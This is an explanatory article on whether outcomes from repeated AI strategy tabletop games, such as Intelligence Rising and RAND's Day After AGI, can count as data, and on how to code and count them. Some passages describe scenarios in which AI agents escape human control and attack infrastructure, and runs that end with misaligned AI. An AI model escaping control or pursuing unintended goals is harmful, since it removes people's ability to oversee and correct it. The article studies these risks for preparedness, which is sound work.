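# Treating outcomes across repeated runs of AI strategy games as data

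## What is an AI strategy game, and what would count as data from one?

An AI strategy game is a role-play exercise in which people make decisions for governments, technology companies and other actors as artificial intelligence (AI) advances. Most are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games that last a few hours, take place around a table or online, and are run by one or a few people. They descend from wargames, which military instructors have used to teach strategy since the late eighteenth century. In a wargame, human players face an immersive scenario of conflict or rivalry, with rules and consequences. The rivals can be armies, companies or diplomats.

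Some organisers have run the same AI strategy game dozens of times with different players. They report recurring outcomes: companies race, parties break agreements, and firms side with their own states. How much this repetition counts as evidence depends a good deal on what happens in a session.

### One turn of play

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build very advanced AI. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

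As part of its move, each team takes up to two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) lists many examples. In a turn assembled from these examples, the US team might offer more visas to AI researchers and press Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons. The Chinese team might invest in semiconductor factories and secretly launch a cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet might open research hubs in Europe and Africa and try to poach a rival's staff, while Tencent might pay for university scholarships and recruit through its video games. The limit of two actions forces teams to choose their priorities, since a US team that uses both on winning the next election has none left for AI.

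The teams also allocate their AI research capacity to advances on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. Radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game, is at the top. A team can keep its research secret.

The facilitator, who runs the session, then resolves all the moves at once. Deciding what each action achieves is called adjudication, and here it combines rules, dice and judgement. Every team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, and its actions both draw on those scores and change them. The result of the Chinese operation depends on each side's cyber power and on a dice roll, so an attack can succeed against a defender of equal strength. Every second turn, dice also decide the US election, adjusted for factors such as the economy and civil unrest. The facilitator narrates the public results, tells the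 secret ones only to those entitled to know, and moves the calendar forward two years. A run, which is one complete session with one group, lasts about four hours and usually ends when somebody develops RTAI. A final roll typically decides whether the RTAI is safe.

Even this single turn produces several kinds of information. The visas were the players' choice, the hacking succeeded partly by chance, and the facilitator largely decided how much it set Alphabet back. Recording only that Alphabet lost its lead mixes all three, though only the players' choice provides much evidence about how people behave in a race.

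### From free play to rules

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game. For the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran versions with almost no fixed rules.

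*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes how those sessions worked. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and generals to robotics firms and advocacy groups, and could take any action they could think of and had time for. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. In one session, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their game ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1% and a universal basic income that kept the public mostly content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. There was also an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across intellectual tasks), and sources rated its safety at anywhere from 25% to 75%.

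Outcomes from free-form games are hard to compare. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their format let them explore many scenarios, "but consequently it is difficult to identify patterns in the scenarios played". After more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants each, they could offer from free-form play only a list of 21 topics, including espionage and religion, that had each come up at least once. Such a list can show little more than that a topic arose. If nobody in a game plays China, for example, the absence of a treaty between Washington and Beijing is not evidence that one is unlikely.

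A five-day design workshop in late summer 2019 produced the first complete structured version, with four fixed teams, a technology tree and numerical scores. Avin and colleagues thought this version offered a better chance of detecting patterns because it constrained play more. In the treaty example, every run now has an American and a Chinese team that could sign a treaty, so a run in which they don't sign one counts as an observation instead of missing data.

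Game designers have argued for at least half a century about how much structure a game should have. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) report the complaints that free-form games cannot be replicated and yield no tangible research results, and that rigid games exclude any development their designers did not think of. Intelligence Rising sits in between, with a fairly rigid system for research and free text for policy. Its designers also had practical reasons for codifying the game, which CSER explains made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. Comparability between runs seems to have been partly a by-product.

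The COVID-19 pandemic moved the game online, where testing began in April 2020 on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. The new version gave each team formal victory conditions, added ways for all the teams to lose together and simplified the technology tree to two lanes. In-person play resumed in 2022 with the same digital materials. The core rules changed little across 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues could treat those runs as one body of experience. They left out runs that used a "policy tree", a mechanic the designers introduced in 2023. That was the right decision for comparing runs, though facilitators still had to improvise a good deal within the rules and did so in different ways.

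### Two other repeated series

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It is based on the group's published scenario, *AI 2027*, which imagines a very fast run-up to AI far beyond human ability. The exercise starts in April 2027, and players decide what happens from then on. By that date in the scenario, an American company has built an AI that outperforms human programmers, and China has stolen its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and is running a copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because it regards this as the last moment in the scenario "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

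According to the group's website, there have been over 30 runs. The scenario itself, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, drew on about 25 earlier tabletop exercises, and the exercise now begins inside that scenario. A run that ends much as the scenario does is therefore weaker confirmation than it might look, since the two share assumptions from the outset. The starting point also settles some things that another game would leave open. In Intelligence Rising, a Chinese team may or may not try to steal an American company's research, whereas in this exercise the theft has already happened.

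Day After AGI is a series of games from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. There is no Chinese team and no company team, and nobody wins. The committee hears a briefing, debates the situation and recommends a response. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and the committee repeats the process. Each game takes two hours and requires no preparation, because RAND wants to repeat it with many different audiences.

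*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players first face a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide. The AI agents escape human control in all four runs because RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so this result is not evidence of how likely such an escape is.

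The discussion can differ from run to run. Dedicated notetakers record which questions the players find they must answer, which capabilities they wish the government had and which plans they wish somebody had drawn up. The researchers made small changes to the scenario and the players' options as they learned from earlier runs, which is sensible for sharpening the discussion but makes runs slightly harder to compare. Smith and colleagues put off any analysis of trends until they have enough runs of a single scenario.

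### Games that teach and games that gather evidence

In all three series, people sit around a table, play roles and argue about AI. The series have different purposes, which affects what a researcher can learn from their outcomes.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise 2020 work by Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguishing four types of game that can inform policy. A system exploration game draws out how experts picture a problem and how they think it could develop. An alternative conditions game compares play under different circumstances to find out how they affect people's decisions. An innovation game is a search for options that break with the status quo. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge players' actions against a standard of how they ought to act.

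RAND's Day After exercises fit the system exploration type best, with some innovation, since the researchers want to know how officials analyze a crisis and what they find missing. All four types require somebody to collect data, but none, as described, produces the probability of a real event. The alternative conditions game comes closest to a statistical result, but that result is only that players in one situation did something more often than players in another.

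Intelligence Rising falls mostly outside this scheme. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a tabletop exercise "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", though they consider it useful for exploring plausible futures because of its open range of actions. CSER intends the game to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students, to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to help researchers study how these audiences think about adversarial moves and medium-term futures. Only the last of these is a research aim, and it concerns how people such as policy staff reason about an AI race, which is worth learning but quite different from how a race would go.

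A teacher and a researcher would make different choices with the same materials. CSER offers to tailor sessions to the organisation that books them, which helps the client but makes sessions harder to compare. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would feel how quickly things could move. In an article on military education, Bartels observes that students in the simplest classroom games make decisions in a world designed entirely by the instructor. Open role-plays give players far more freedom, but she sees another danger there, that play can teach a wrong lesson very effectively.

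A teaching game can still be a source of evidence. The US Naval War College ran games for its officers between the world wars, and these influenced the tactics that later dominated the Pacific theatre. Bartels attributes the new ideas to many runs with varied scenarios, roles and rules, and to a permanent staff who analysed the games and did further research between them. On this account, the work that turns games into evidence happens mainly outside the sessions, in deciding what to vary and comparing the results.

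Follow-up research outside the games matters too. *When the world's at stake*, a game designer's article in War on the Rocks, points to RAND's games about defending the Baltic states. Analysts compared results across different players and conditions, and later studies examined specific capabilities in more detail. The article suggests that if an opponent in a game makes a surprising move, researchers can look for signs of it in that country's doctrine or past behaviour. Researchers have less evidence to check AI strategy games against, because no country has a long record of behaviour in a race for AGI.

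In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) divide wargaming slightly differently, into teaching, exploration and analysis. They define analysis as play that researchers have set up to answer a specific question with data, and they complain that people often confuse exploration with it. Participants and designers tend to leave a rich discussion among experts believing they have learned something general.

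### Three claims a set of runs might support

News coverage can move quickly from a game's results to claims about the world. Axios (2025), in *Seeing the future of AI*, reported that six years of Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will drive reckless adoption of unsafe technology. This could mean that such adoption can happen, that it happens often in the game, or that it is likely in the world.

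One run can be enough to support the modest claim that an outcome is possible. If a team that is losing the race attacks the leader just before RTAI arrives, the run shows a path to the attack that several people found while each pursued a role's interests. The path may be one that no single analyst would have written down. It still needs a plausibility check, because the facilitator allowed every step and may have been too generous. Some games also include improbable steps by design. Avin and colleagues told free-form players that about one action in ten should be something they gave only a 10% chance of being taken, which means about four such actions in a run of 40. Goldblum and Reddie call the product of a single game "a" potential future, with the emphasis on "a".

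An in-game frequency is the share of runs in which an outcome occurred, and a claim that something happens often in the game is a claim about that share. To support it, researchers have to define the outcome before counting it, for example by deciding whether a joint press statement counts as an international agreement. They also need a record of every run, including the dull ones, and the runs have to be similar enough to count together. The number of runs matters too. An outcome with a true rate of one half would still occur in all of four runs about 6% of the time. With 43 runs and an observed share near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, assuming the runs are independent.

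Estimating real-world likelihood, the probability that the corresponding event happens outside the game, requires everything above and also grounds for applying the game's results to the world. A frequency estimates the chance of an outcome *given* this starting point, these rules, this facilitator and players like these. For it to carry over, the players would have to choose roughly as real leaders would, and adjudication would have to reward and punish those choices roughly as the world does. The starting point also needs a probability of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a game opens partway through a scenario, as the AI Futures Project's does, that war breaks out in 20% of runs, and that play from the opening onwards mirrors reality perfectly. If the opening situation has a one in four chance of coming about, the runs support a 5% chance of war by that route, but they provide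 no estimate for any other route.

Specialists disagree about whether more runs can show what is likely to happen. Goldblum and Reddie suggest that a statistical collection of repeated trials might identify the most likely future, which a single game cannot do. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargames, also wants analysts to look for patterns across games. But it says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a conflict or crisis, and that they are valuable because they show how and why players reached an outcome.

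## What patterns have been reported across runs?

The largest body of reported patterns comes from the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped the recurring patterns into twelve clusters, ranging from espionage to disruptions of the chip supply. Most clusters concern racing, failed coordination, or alliances between companies and states. They are based on the memories and notes of three facilitators, not on a tally of runs, so almost all frequencies are given in words such as "often" or "usually". The two findings closest to real counts are that no team delayed RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, and that China seized Taiwan's chip factories in around a third of the most recent runs.

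### Racing

When companies publish all their research, a race between them "almost always" develops. A published breakthrough helps every company, so several can start on the next advance in the technology tree at the same time. The company teams recruit and poach researchers, and they favour research that increases their capacity for further research.

In most runs, governments join the race by funding their companies, buying services from them or forming partnerships with them. Direct races between states occur in "a large minority of games" and often require a state to nationalise a company first, because the companies are better at the research. When the American and Chinese governments mostly stay out of the race, American companies have a better chance of reaching RTAI before their Chinese rivals, but they often neglect safety, and China sometimes responds with violence.

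Often, more than one team develops RTAI on the final turn. Each of these teams then rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each roll had a 70% chance of success (an invented number), a lone winner's system would be safe 70% of the time, but two teams' systems would both be safe only 49% of the time, and three teams' only 34%. A close finish is therefore more dangerous in this game, even if every team has been at least as careful as a lone winner would have been.

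In "quite a few games", the team in second place attacks to stop the leader from achieving RTAI. That team is usually a bloc of one state and one of its companies, and it can be American or Chinese. In a typical case, China and Tencent learn from published research or from spying that Alphabet is close, and they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work or copy it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the attackers feel justified because no treaty guarantees what will happen to other states once somebody has RTAI, so a rival's success can look like a threat to their own state's existence.

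Some of these conflicts became military, and in a few runs players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators never saw military conflict improve an ending. It destroyed data centres, deprived the teams of researchers and safety work, and gave whoever was left a strong reason to deploy quickly.

Theft of AI model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. It matters most when one bloc leads in research and the other in cyber power, a split the facilitators found "surprisingly common" late in a run. A successful theft in the last turn can wipe out a lead that took the other bloc the whole session to build, and a team that never secured its systems may not expect it. Cyber power occasionally wins a run outright before anyone reaches RTAI. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up troops. They suggest this is because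 teams can hide cyber power, and because players seemed to think using it broke fewer norms.

Computing power becomes a source of conflict in most runs. In "around a third of the most recent games", it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military took control of the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips. The study gives no other event even a rough fraction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not define "most recent", so the third could be three runs out of nine or seven out of 20. Across all the runs, Taiwan often comes up but generally doesn't decide the result. Losing the factories slows American AI research without stopping it, and in some cases China benefits by restarting production for itself.

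The starkest finding is that no team delayed deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the choice of waiting in almost all runs. If "almost all" means about 40 runs, the true rate of such delays could still be up to about 7% for this game and players like these, which is low. Ignorance of AI safety doesn't seem to explain this, since many players already knew about it and at least one team took on the role of championing it in almost every run.

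The companies' behaviour earlier in the run may partly explain this. Company teams spend a lot of time telling both governments, including the rival one, how important safety is. But a company racing for RTAI tends either to ignore safety research until the end or to press governments to pay for it, because a company that pays alone falls behind. Close to deployment, it hurriedly assigns research capacity to whichever safety technologies are missing. By the time the facilitator offers a delay, the team may have a rival one turn behind and only minutes of the session left. The session's time limit has no obvious counterpart outside the game.

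### Failed coordination

Few runs produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and in those, "defections are common". Under an optional rule, facilitators can test an agreement by secretly asking each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. They also indicate how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much work the parties put into verification. Usually at least one party with significant research capacity defects.

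This is less certain than it may sound. If "few" means five runs with an agreement and "common" means that four of those agreements broke down, the usual 95% interval for the defection rate would run from about 28% to more than 99%. The facilitators' experience shows that players sometimes betray a treaty within an hour of negotiating it, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would.

Players broke other promises as well as treaties. In most runs, teams used underhanded tactics in private while publicly denouncing others for unethical behaviour. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty that barred it from advancing AI capabilities until all the safety research was complete, then did capabilities research in secret. Audits of companies' work might have caught this, but players rarely prioritised them.

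The timing of negotiations seems to matter a great deal. Races often lead to talks near the end of the game, and facilitators think this is especially likely when players portray American and Chinese leaders more realistically. Under time pressure, these talks usually fail to find terms that satisfy both states. When the parties do draft a hurried agreement, one of them often defects, and cyber or military conflict follows in the closing minutes.

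In most runs, companies progress faster than governments can plan for, often because the governments have been busy with other issues. Policies tend to address the problems of the previous AI product, and some government players are still working on misinformation and data governance while companies are pursuing RTAI. Strong early action on safety doesn't always last, since players sometimes shift their attention to other goals in later turns. The game tracks the result in a shared score for global stability, which in one illustration falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

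American elections make long-term commitments harder still. US teams sometimes spend whole turns trying to get their president or party re-elected, although AI becomes the deciding election issue in only a few runs, near the end. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president is "usually very disruptive", because the new administration tends to abandon earlier agreements. How disruptive it is depends on how the players portray the new president. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so the pattern may partly reflect the players' idea of a Republican president, or their difficulty in playing one.

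The facilitators associate the runs that ended well with states that coordinated, for instance by sharing research, working together on safety or agreeing on common regulation. Pausing AI development before RTAI also frequently led to better outcomes, because it left time to verify that systems were safe. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several turns and then signed agreements with strict verification. The facilitators came to think that such agreements often also need to guarantee that states with opposing political systems will survive, whoever gets RTAI first. Runs in which everybody kept a treaty still typically ended with a dice roll.

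Some groups could pause early, but no team would delay at the last minute for imminent safety reasons. This is because a last-minute delay requires the leading team to give up RTAI when it is within reach and another team may get it instead. When groups pause early, nobody has RTAI yet and every team gives up about the same thing.

It's harder to say whether coordination caused the good endings, because nobody assigned some groups to coordinate and others to compete. Groups that agree in the second turn may be more cooperative or better informed than others, and they might have avoided a conflict anyway. The facilitators also regard the cautious approaches as "perhaps less realistic", so they presumably expect them to be rarer in the world than in the game.

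### Alliances between companies and states

Four teams start a run, but often only two sides remain by the end. China and its technology company, Tencent or Baidu, "effectively" act as one. The facilitators introduce them as separate teams, but the players tend to spend most of their turns planning together at one table, unprompted.

Coordinating the American side takes more work. US government players spend the early turns trying to persuade the technology companies to join forces with them or agree on a strategy, and the companies often want something in return, such as favourable regulation. The companies can bargain hard because their research capacity and available cash grow to match or exceed the government's. These negotiations often cover autonomous weapons. In quite a few runs, the companies agree to develop them in exchange for government resources, and in others they refuse.

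Joint organisations, such as an industry body for AI safety or a public-private partnership to develop new capabilities, tend to appear in the middle of a run. Late in the run, China often nationalises its company, while the American companies are more likely to enter a partnership. Full nationalisation is less common in the United States, partly because facilitators make a US team pass extra checks that represent lawsuits or opposition in Congress. American players very rarely invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private production for national defence.

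In many American partnerships, the company keeps the final decision on deploying RTAI, while the government provides the military force to protect the system. American companies also act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do.

The facilitators concluded that China generally has more success in coordinating internally towards safe RTAI. They describe its teams as typically more responsible and predictable than the American ones, and companies as the least responsible actors. The judgements about China are based on how players portrayed it, so they are evidence of what those players believe about China. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, and many of them were less comfortable in the Chinese roles than in the Western ones.

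The alliances also affect the race, because two blocs that share research and combine their cyber power are better at attacking each other than four separate teams would be. Cooperation within a bloc reduces rivalry between a company and its own government, but does not by itself bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement.

### What officials and analysts did in RAND's crises

RAND scripts the crises in its Day After AGI series, so the patterns to look for are in the players' questions, disagreements and recommendations. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues often state whether a topic came up in all four runs, in two or in one, which provides real but very small counts.

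Fifty people took part in the four runs, and the groups were quite different. All 11 people in one group were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 in another were junior analysts. A topic that came up in both groups is at least not limited to one profession.

All four groups debated who had carried out the cyberattack, and their answer largely determined what they wanted to do. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong attribution would be very damaging. However, RAND's first briefing explicitly asked players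 to consider attribution, so it is unsurprising that every group did.

The responses to the second briefing, which confirmed that AI agents were behind the attack, are somewhat more informative. All four groups tried to counterattack without knowing how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel set up before any such crisis. Simulated staff had given the players some options to discuss, so the players did not come up with every idea themselves.

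The topics that came up less often show gaps in the players' plans. Every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign partners, but only one pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the communications needed for it. Two groups discussed how the public would react, but neither reached a conclusion. Some of their members wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed.

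Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to a race, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

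Much depended on whether players thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did took aggressive options more seriously, even ones that might destabilise relations with China. People in the same roles, with the same briefing, can therefore favour either racing or restraint depending on what they believe about the technology, a point the Intelligence Rising findings leave unclear. If most players in a series share one of these beliefs, the series could produce a very consistent pattern that another set of players would not repeat.

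RAND has also run a scenario called Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants. In it, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that players' recommendations depended on questions such as whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them entirely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

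By autumn 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. The average was fewer than six runs per scenario, so the total doesn't provide a large sample of any one crisis. RAND's Rich Girven writes that "each run adds data" and describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

RAND Europe, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one session in each country, with 15 to 20 players acting as Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed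 and funded the model's developer, so it cannot act against the company without admitting its own failure. In the second turn, a competitor releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Others can then run that model themselves, so the government's influence over the first developer is of little use.

The same issues dominated all three sessions. Officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model and relied on the developer's account of its risks. They also argued over whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and players wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly. Because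 the scenario creates the dependence on the developer, the most useful results are probably the priorities officials chose in response, such as using public funding and procurement to get more information from companies.

### What the AI Futures Project reports

The AI Futures Project has published much less about its results. Its *About Us* page summarises more than 30 runs in a few sentences. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. There are "always cyberattacks", Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and in a few runs the conflict escalates to a third world war. Some governments fail to react and leave power to the leading company. The advanced AI follows human intentions in some runs, while in others it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

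"Always" is effectively a count, since it means every one of more than 30 runs. But China steals the American model before play begins, so players inherit a cyber conflict, and their continuing it doesn't show that one would start. The frequent arrival of superintelligence is weaker evidence for a similar reason, because AI is already so advanced at the start. The invasions and world wars are more interesting because neither has happened when play begins, but "sometimes" and "a few" are too vague for any calculation.

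### Where the series agree, and where they can't be compared

Some findings recur across games by different designers. In both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, cyber operations are extremely common and Taiwan is a possible site of war. RAND's players also thought of the Taiwan Strait when they suspected China. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent observations would be, because all the designers and many of the players follow the same public debate about chips and Taiwan.

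A more striking pattern is the difficulty of diplomacy under time pressure. Late negotiations usually fail in Intelligence Rising, the European officials found negotiations too slow, and RAND's American players wanted a channel to Beijing in place before the crisis. The games differ in their rules, players and type of crisis, so a quirk of one design is unlikely to explain all three results. Short sessions could still exaggerate the problem in every case, because governments have more than a few minutes to negotiate a treaty, even in an emergency.

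Another shared theme is that governments depend on companies for information. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe states that are constantly catching up with the last generation of AI. In Two Moonshots, players needed to judge whether a company had really built AGI, and the European officials had only the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

Beyond these themes, comparisons quickly run into differences in what players were able to decide.

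| Event | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND, Robot Insurgency | RAND Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of AI research | Players may attempt it | China has already stolen a model | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Company and state join forces | Players negotiate it | Varies; some governments cede power to the company | No company team | The state has already backed the company |
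| AI is unsafe or escapes control | A final roll typically decides | Varies between runs | RAND writes it into the second turn | The danger is criminal misuse |
| A foreign state breaks a treaty | Players choose, sometimes in secret | No frequency reported | No foreign team | No foreign team |

Few runs of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow down, while all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China. This difference doesn't show that RAND's officials and analysts are more cooperative than the players of Intelligence Rising, because the games put them in different situations. The RAND players faced an AI that was already attacking both countries, and they only had to recommend cooperation to an imaginary president. In Intelligence Rising, the danger is still in the future, the rival may be about to win, and another group of people has to accept the terms and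 then keep to them.

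## How are records of play turned into findings?

The patterns reported from Intelligence Rising are based on what three facilitators remembered, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their study a "reflection paper". How they collected and combined those memories affects how much a reader can conclude from the findings.

### From a session to a list of patterns

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each run. It covered the date, place, players and any changes to the format, with space to describe the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also ranked the presence of eleven themes, including agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers.

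The 43 runs produced 17 completed forms. For about a quarter of the runs, the facilitator wrote the client a report on similar topics. Between about 15 and 26 runs have neither a form nor a report, depending on how many have both.

Alexander Saeri, the only co-author who had not facilitated, then gave each facilitator a refresher document of the forms from their own runs. The group agreed on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours had recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views. Each facilitator wrote answers alone before Saeri led a session on an online whiteboard, where the answers appeared as sticky notes. The facilitators grouped the notes, agreed on a label for each group and added observations as they talked. Their answers about recurring storylines became the twelve clusters.

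A narrative written soon after a run is less likely to suffer from fading memory, and people who write their lists alone can't simply follow whoever speaks first. Still, the procedure produces structured recollection. No one went through each of the 43 runs and marked whether an agreement had collapsed.

Recollection probably favours dramatic runs, since a session that ends in nuclear war is easier to remember than one in which two companies quietly shared safety research. The facilitators also remembered different runs. Avin facilitated 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly, so each ran less than half of the total. A statement about "most games" therefore combines three partial impressions. Because the facilitators merged their lists in conversation, readers of the clusters can't tell whether all three had written down a pattern independently or one had raised it and the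 others recognised it.

Researchers can decide on themes together and still measure how closely their separate labelling agreed. In *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (2026), a study of game stories that language models adapt during play, two researchers read 12 survey transcripts and the matching game logs. Each labelled the text line by line independently, one producing 47 labels and the other 52. They measured 78% agreement before reconciling their differences, then settled on six themes through discussion. They also checked the themes against the logs, for example by matching players' complaints about opaque endings to the exact end conditions that had failed. The study is small and isn't about arms races, but the same check would suit Intelligence Rising, where researchers could compare a facilitator's memory of a betrayal with the slides and messages from that run.

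### What counts as a broken agreement

Turning records into counts requires content analysis, in which researchers sort material into categories by written rules. These rules form a codebook, which defines each category, specifies the unit that coders label (a run, a turn or a single action) and settles borderline cases in advance.

Some games produce records that are easy to label. In SIGNAL, a wargame about three fictional countries, players choose from a fixed set of economic, military and diplomatic moves. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how an analyst might label each round. If two players attack each other with infantry, the round is "conventional conflict", and if one of them launches a nuclear weapon in the next round, that round is "nuclear attack". The online version logs every move, so labelling requires little interpretation.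 Policy actions in Intelligence Rising are free text and require much more interpretation. If Tencent pays for university scholarships, a coder could reasonably call it recruitment, public relations or foreign influence.

Suppose researchers apply a code called "agreement broken", with the run as the unit, to ten runs in which the parties sign a treaty halting research on AI capabilities (the numbers are invented). In three runs, a state openly withdraws. In four others, a company secretly continues the banned research and no other player finds out. In one, a company fails an audit, but it may only have kept poor records. In the other two, everybody complies.

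| Definition of "agreement broken" | Runs that count | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal only | 3 | 30% |
| Open withdrawal or failed audit | 4 | 40% |
| Open withdrawal or secret research | 7 | 70% |
| Any of these | 8 | 80% |

Two researchers could watch the same play, and one could report that agreements usually hold while the other reported that they usually fail, because they define a breach differently. Both definitions can be valid, depending on the research question. A study of whether treaties reassure rivals might count only the breaches that rivals can see, while a study of whether players comply would also have to count secret ones, such as Microsoft's hidden capabilities research.

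The rate of broken treaties depends on the denominator as much as on the definition of "broken". If ten of twenty runs produce one treaty each, and eight of those treaties are broken under the broadest definition, the rate is 40% of runs but 80% of treaties. Counting treaties instead of runs can also let one group of players dominate the result, because a group that signs four treaties in a run and breaks them all adds four cases rather than one.

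A codebook for Intelligence Rising would also need a rule for attempted cheating. Facilitators may secretly ask each party to an agreement whether it will comply or cheat, but they don't have to. The record can therefore include an intention to cheat that led to nothing, but only in runs where facilitators asked. If coders counted intentions as breaches, breaches would look more common in those runs, even if players were equally dishonest in all of them.

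People who did not run the sessions should code the records. A facilitator who decided that a cyber operation had wrecked a treaty will probably read the record that way afterwards. But outside coders know only what somebody wrote down or recorded, so they are likely to miss events such as secret research. Online play helps in one respect, because typed messages survive. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to follow the overall story online, with many parallel video calls and private messages, so the facilitator's own narrative may be weaker in the runs that left the most text. SIGNAL's designers faced a similar problem with their board version, where note-takers could miss important remarks.

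### Measuring agreement between coders

When two people code the same runs, the share on which they agree is a flattering measure, because they would agree on some runs by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is calculated as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two coders would match if each assigned codes at random, in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

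Suppose two coders read the records of 20 runs and mark whether an agreement was broken. Both say yes for eight runs and both say no for seven. Only the first coder says yes for three, and only the second says yes for two. They agree on 15 runs, or 75%. The first coder says yes in 55% of runs and the second in 50%, so by chance they would both say yes in 27.5% of runs (0.55 × 0.50) and both say no in 22.5% (0.45 × 0.50). Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

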